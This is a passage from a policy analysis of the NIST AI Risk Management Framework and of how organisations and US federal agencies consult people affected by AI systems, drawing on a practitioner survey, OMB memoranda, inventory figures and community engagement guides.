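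BSA also wanted NIST to clarify that executives should have a role in go/no-go decisions on high-risk systems. A good argument for this is that somebody has to answer for the result. If a tenants' panel had approved the screening tool, the vendor could blame the panel for the wrong flags. This is a weaker objection to giving the panel a veto, because a panel that can only block a launch is not responsible for what the company chooses to launch.

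Small firms have a fair complaint about cost. NIST acknowledges that they may face different challenges from large ones, and quarterly meetings with tenants would be a serious burden for a company of ten people. Avanade, a technology consultancy, suggested in its notes on NIST's March draft that smaller organisations can manage risk well without the same depth of analysis or investment. For example, several small vendors could share one panel of tenants. But a firm's size is a poor guide to how much consultation its product needs, since ten people can run software that scores 50,000 applicants a year.

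Unlike some other business commenters, Avanade wanted more attention to affected people. In March it pointed out that many of them, such as pedestrians in the path of a driverless car, never use the system. It also worried that companies would add AI risks to their ordinary risk registers and then put protecting their own assets ahead of protecting the public. It complained that NIST's August draft had almost nothing on communicating with affected people when a system goes live. Another comment on that draft, *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle*, proposed a new stage called "Address grievances", in which affected people would take part. It also argued that NIST's lifecycle lacked steps for buyers of off-the-shelf products such as background checks. That gap matters to tenants, who usually deal with the landlord rather than the vendor.

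The hardest objection is that nobody may be entitled to speak for a community. Voucher holders might want the vendor to leave them out of the tool, while applicants with poor credit but a perfect rent record might want it to launch. The ACLU itself criticises NIST for writing about "society" as if it were one party, when societies contain groups with opposed needs, but it doesn't explain who would choose the community's decision-makers. An organisation can survey groups that disagree, but giving them all a veto would make any launch very unlikely.

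This problem affects only the ACLU's request that communities become decision-makers. Its other requests would let people opt out, correct their records or contest decisions, and a person who does any of these speaks only for herself. NIST could have adopted those requests without settling who represents tenants, and they seem to be the best part of the ACLU's case.

One argument against more participation is that it can exploit the people consulted. The ACLU makes this argument about data. It says that developers often take data from marginalised communities, and that collecting more to correct bias can itself be "actively exploitative". It cites a 2019 article in The Atlantic on allegations that Google used homeless people to train a Pixel phone. The ACLU wanted guidance on informed consent, on the incentives that lead people to share data, and on when to pay them.

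Consultation can go wrong in the same way. Rejected applicants might spend an evening describing the worst months of their lives, and then the vendor improves its product and advertises it as "developed with tenants". Arnstein similarly worried that participation without power lets those in charge claim that they considered every side. It helps to pay participants and to tell them beforehand what they can change. If they can't change anything, the vendor would do better not to consult them.

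### The revision ordered in 2025

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework. According to NIST's notice, the revision is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to climate change. NIST had already planned a formal review by 2028, but the ordered revision has a narrower purpose. In August 2026, NIST's website still described the revision as in progress.

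The order clearly covers Govern 3, which is about "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". It probably covers Govern 3.1, on diverse teams, and it may cover Map 1.2, where NIST asks for "demographic diversity" among the people who establish a system's context. If NIST deleted those two words, it could keep the rest of Map 1.2, which is about expertise and working across disciplines.

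The order doesn't mention affected people, consultation or appeals. Nothing in it requires NIST to change Map 5.2, Govern 5, Measure 1.3, 3.3 and 4.3, or Manage 4.3, or to stop counting affected people as AI actors. This is partly luck, because in March 2022 Govern 5 was about ensuring that "diversity, equity, inclusion, accessibility, and cultural considerations" from potentially impacted people were "fully taken into account". If NIST had kept that wording, the order would have applied to the framework's main category on engagement. By August, NIST had changed it to "robust stakeholder engagement", a weaker commitment to affected people but one that is now easier to retain in the framework.

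Removing the DEI clauses could change how organisations involve affected people. By BSA's logic, a company that no longer tries to build a diverse team has more reason to consult outsiders. NIST could say so when it rewrites the introduction to Map. If it only deletes the references to diversity, companies will have less advice on whom to include in their teams, and the advice on consulting outsiders will be no firmer than before.

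## Do organisations consult affected people in practice?

Companies that develop AI often consult a system's users, but rarely the other people it affects. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 32 per cent expected their system to affect non-users, but only 11 per cent had involved any in its development. US federal agencies have had to seek feedback since 2024, but their records are too incomplete to show whether they consult affected people more often than companies do.

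### What companies do

Kallina and colleagues began with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, UN bodies and advocacy groups, to find out why they recommend stakeholder involvement. They left out guidance written by companies, because they wanted to compare the documents with what companies do. NIST's AI RMF 1.0 is one of the 56. The documents describe five main benefits:

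- giving affected communities a share of decision-making power (26 organisations);
- understanding the social setting in which a system will operate (26);
- anticipating risks (22);
- increasing public understanding and trust (16);
- letting outsiders scrutinise and monitor systems (15).

The paper doesn't break these totals down by document. NIST's framework leaves the decisions with the organisation, so it fits the other four benefits better than the first.

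The survey asked respondents about one system they had worked on, so most answers describe experience rather than intentions. The counts below were calculated from the percentages and sample sizes in the paper.

| Group | Respondents who expected the system to affect this group | Of those, how many involved the group |
|---|---|---|
| End users | 97 | 60 (62%) |
| Affected non-users | 42 | 6 (14%) |
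| General public | 37 | 3 (8%) |

Respondents who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely than others to involve that group. Kallina and colleagues conclude that involvement doesn't depend on impact, which is a little too strong, because a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. For example, 8 per cent of respondents who expected an effect on the public involved the public, compared with 2 per cent of the others. More importantly, 36 of the 42 respondents who expected their system to affect non-users didn't involve any.

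Companies also tend to consult people late. The most common methods were testing a prototype (42 per cent) and testing usability (41 per cent), which usually happen after a company has decided what a system is for. For instance, a tenant-screening vendor might watch landlords try out its report long after it had decided to score tenants. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with users or affected people. Nearly all said their own management, or a customer's, had set the objectives, and only three had used outside views to check whether those objectives were worth pursuing. In NIST's terms, most of this consultation comes too late to inform the first go/no-go decision.

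The reasons for involving people were mostly commercial. Respondents wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58 per cent) or concerns (52 per cent), make the product easier to use (48 per cent) or fit it to customers' expectations (41 per cent). Only 28 per cent mentioned legal requirements, but those who did ranked them as their second most important reason. Fewer wanted to increase public trust (14 per cent) or give some agency to the people affected (11 per cent). "Needs" and "concerns" could include those of affected people, but the interviewees mostly talked about clients and sales.

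Developers often decided whom to involve (44 per cent), as did senior executives and the legal team (35 per cent each). Only 14 per cent of respondents said that someone responsible for ethics had a say.

### Why companies don't ask more widely

Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management. He said management's interest depended on "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers". He had also felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

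Besides money, resistance within the company can be an obstacle. Seven interviewees said that stakeholders might contradict what managers or colleagues already believed about a product, and one attributed this to people "managing egos and careers". Nearly half of all interviewees had trouble getting their company to act on what stakeholders said. In the survey, 23 per cent named their company's attitude as a barrier.

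Kallina and colleagues conclude that companies consult people mainly to sell products and avoid legal trouble, and that this does little to achieve the five benefits. They rate such consultation's contribution as very low for sharing power and building public trust, and low for outside scrutiny. They rate it as medium for understanding a system's setting and anticipating risks, but only for commercially important groups. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, though they are consistent with the survey.

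The percentages are not good estimates for the whole industry. The survey used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach. Of the 130 respondents, 99 came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest came through the researchers' own online networks. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on related filters and screening questions. Among respondents, 82 per cent were men, 84 per cent lived in Europe, and a quarter had worked on AI for less than a year. The advertisement mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who already cared about it, so the true figures could be lower.

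The study did not look specifically at organisations that use the NIST framework, and there appears to be no published research on whether they consult affected people more than other organisations do.

Earlier research points the same way. Kallina and colleagues describe three studies from 2023:

- Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed practitioners in commercial AI labs who were in favour of public participation. They knew the theory but rarely saw it at work, and blamed the time and money it takes.
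- Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research articles on projects that involved stakeholders. Most projects didn't let them influence the core objectives.
- Eric Corbett and colleagues placed academic AI projects on Arnstein's ladder and found a similar pattern.

The 2025 survey added figures for commercial systems, including some evidence on whether regulation helps. Among respondents who built systems for regulated industries, 17 per cent involved affected non-users, compared with 5 per cent in unregulated industries, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The differences for internal legal teams (59 against 29 per cent) and external risk assessors (17 against 2 per cent) were significant. Regulation may therefore lead companies to involve lawyers and assessors more reliably than affected people. The survey paper calls for the law to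 require an impact assessment at the start of a project that reports how affected communities helped to set the system's objective.

### When consultation is compulsory

US federal agencies are a partial test of that idea. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, issued M-24-10, a memorandum on their use of AI. It replaced this with M-25-21 in April 2025. Both are binding, unlike the NIST framework. Under M-25-21, an agency must meet minimum practices for "high-impact" AI or stop using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that this includes software that helps decide who gets public housing.

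The duty to consult is weaker than the other duties. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, point out that in both memoranda OMB strictly requires testing before deployment, but expects agencies to incorporate public feedback only "where appropriate". In M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to give "end users and the public" an option to submit feedback, and to use that feedback in their decisions about the AI. An agency could do this with a comment form on its website. OMB also recommends, but does not require, usability tests, customer surveys and public hearings. It mentions "affected groups" only in the last item on the list, which covers any other suitable process.

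M-25-21 also dropped some protections for affected people. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that M-24-10 required agencies to give public notice of their AI systems in plain language and to maintain opt-outs for systems that affected people's rights. M-25-21 has neither requirement, though it keeps human review and appeals "when appropriate". Federal agencies therefore had a rule on opt-outs for about a year. The framework still has none, although the ACLU asked NIST for opt-outs in 2022.

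Agencies can also avoid the minimum practices. OMB exempts small, temporary pilots, although agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI systems, but these contain little information about consultation. According to ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), 206 systems in the 2024 inventory got extensions of up to a year to meet the minimum practices, but an extension doesn't show which practice was missing.

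The 2025 inventory has a question on public consultation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of the agencies' answers, lists 445 high-impact systems. Agencies reported that consultation was established for 47 of them (about 11 per cent) and in progress for 81, and left the question blank for the other 317. They reported established consultation for about 37 per cent of the 128 systems with an answer.

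A blank doesn't mean nobody was consulted. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an answer only for high-impact systems that are fully deployed, so some of the 317 systems with blanks may still be in development. The questions on testing and impact assessment also have 317 or 318 blanks, which suggests agencies skipped the whole set of questions, not just this one. Agencies had to publish their inventories by 28 January 2026, about two months before the deadline for meeting the minimum practices.

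A positive answer isn't very informative either, because OMB asks about end users and the public in the same question. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs 215 of the 445 systems, including one that summarises clinical data, according to Government Executive (2026). If the department asked its doctors about the summaries, it could report that it had consulted end users without speaking to any veterans. Agencies also write the answers themselves, and no one appears to audit them independently.

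The inventory's figures on appeals, which are easier to define, are worrying. According to AI Analytics, agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 high-impact systems. They reported that one was in progress for 78 and considered the question not applicable to 34.

Some systems may also escape the rules because of how agencies classify them. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies declared 110 systems not to be high-impact even though OMB presumes that systems of their kind are high-impact. Many said that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Several agencies also removed the high-impact label from systems around the April 2026 deadline. Some of these changes may be correct, but the "principal basis" test is weak. Friedler, who worked on M-24-10 in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that AI is often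 one part of a process that also involves people, which makes it hard to tell whether the AI is the principal basis for the result. SafeRent made an argument similar to the agencies' when it said that landlords, not its software, decided whom to accept.

Canada's federal directive on automated decisions is firmer, requiring agencies to consult certain stakeholders from the start of a project, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026). The article suggests adding a public comment period and a duty to respond to feedback before an agency uses AI for sensitive purposes. The duty to respond would be especially useful because people could then see whether their comments made any difference.

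### What practical guides add

Organisations that want to consult affected people will find more practical help outside the NIST framework. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society groups, published a guide for companies in 2025. The GovAI Coalition, a network of US public agencies, published one for governments in March 2026. Both guides cover questions that NIST leaves mostly open, such as whom to invite and what to tell them afterwards.

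The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* has a worksheet for choosing participants. An agency first identifies the technique behind a system, such as risk scoring or facial recognition, and looks for evidence that it works less well for some groups. It then picks at least three groups to prioritise and finds organisations that already represent them. A tenant-screening vendor that did this would probably find the SafeRent case and prioritise voucher holders.

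Partnership on AI advises companies to recruit people who are likely to be affected by a product but won't use it, as well as critics of the company or of AI. It also suggests publishing the selection criteria so that people can object if the company has left somebody out. Its beginners' guide, *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, explains why a company's own staff are a poor substitute. Employees are easy to reach, but they may not criticise a product if they fear for their jobs, and they may differ from the wider community in income or education. This is a good reason to be wary of NIST's suggestion that engagement can vary with the makeup of the internal team.

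Both guides advise organisations to decide in advance what participants can change. Partnership on AI recommends telling participants about these limits before they start. GovAI Coalition describes five levels of involvement, from informing people to letting them make the final decision. Its planning form includes a question about which decisions the public can affect, so an agency can discover that there are none before it takes up people's time.

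The handbook's template invitation offers a 90-minute session for up to eight people, with a $100 gift card for each and $300 for the organisation that helps to arrange it. These payments come to at most $1,100 a session, or $3,300 for three groups with one session each, before staff time, food and interpreters. The whole process usually takes two to six months. Within about a month of the sessions, the agency should tell participants what it heard and how this influenced the project. Under NIST's Map 5.2, an organisation only has to document this for itself.

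The guides differ on whether engagement delays AI projects. GovAI Coalition suggests telling reluctant managers that early engagement "does not delay AI implementation" because it prevents disputes later, but offers no data for this. Partnership on AI lists slower product launches among the common challenges. The second view is more realistic for companies, since a six-month consultation would be a long delay for a firm that releases a new version every month.

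Neither guide removes the obstacles that the interviewees described. Partnership on AI acknowledges that companies can end an engagement at any time and use the results "as they see fit", and that participants may have little or no control over either decision. It also warns that different groups may give opposing feedback, but it only advises interpreting their views carefully and doesn't say whose should prevail.

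### A city that changed its plans

In San José, California, residents' input changed an AI system. The city piloted software that detects objects on its streets, to help make them safer. During the first phase, it ran public surveys, attended neighbourhood meetings and spoke to cycling groups and to the Lived Experience Advisory Board of Silicon Valley, whose members have been homeless. According to the GovAI Coalition, the city then removed homeless encampments and graffiti from the tests because of privacy concerns, and began with potholes and rubbish.

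People living in an encampment would have been affected individuals in NIST's sense. The city kept the final decision, so this was probably consultation on Arnstein's ladder. It still had an effect, partly because the city asked while it was deciding what to detect. If it had waited until the software was in use across the city, removing a feature would have been harder, and the software might already have recorded many encampments.

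The handbook's account doesn't mention the NIST framework, so there is no evidence that the framework played any part. The account is also short and comes from an organisation that promotes engagement. It doesn't specify which group's comments were decisive or whether the city has permanently ruled out detecting encampments. In the next phase, the city plans to add detection of hazards that residents raised, such as blocked bike lanes.
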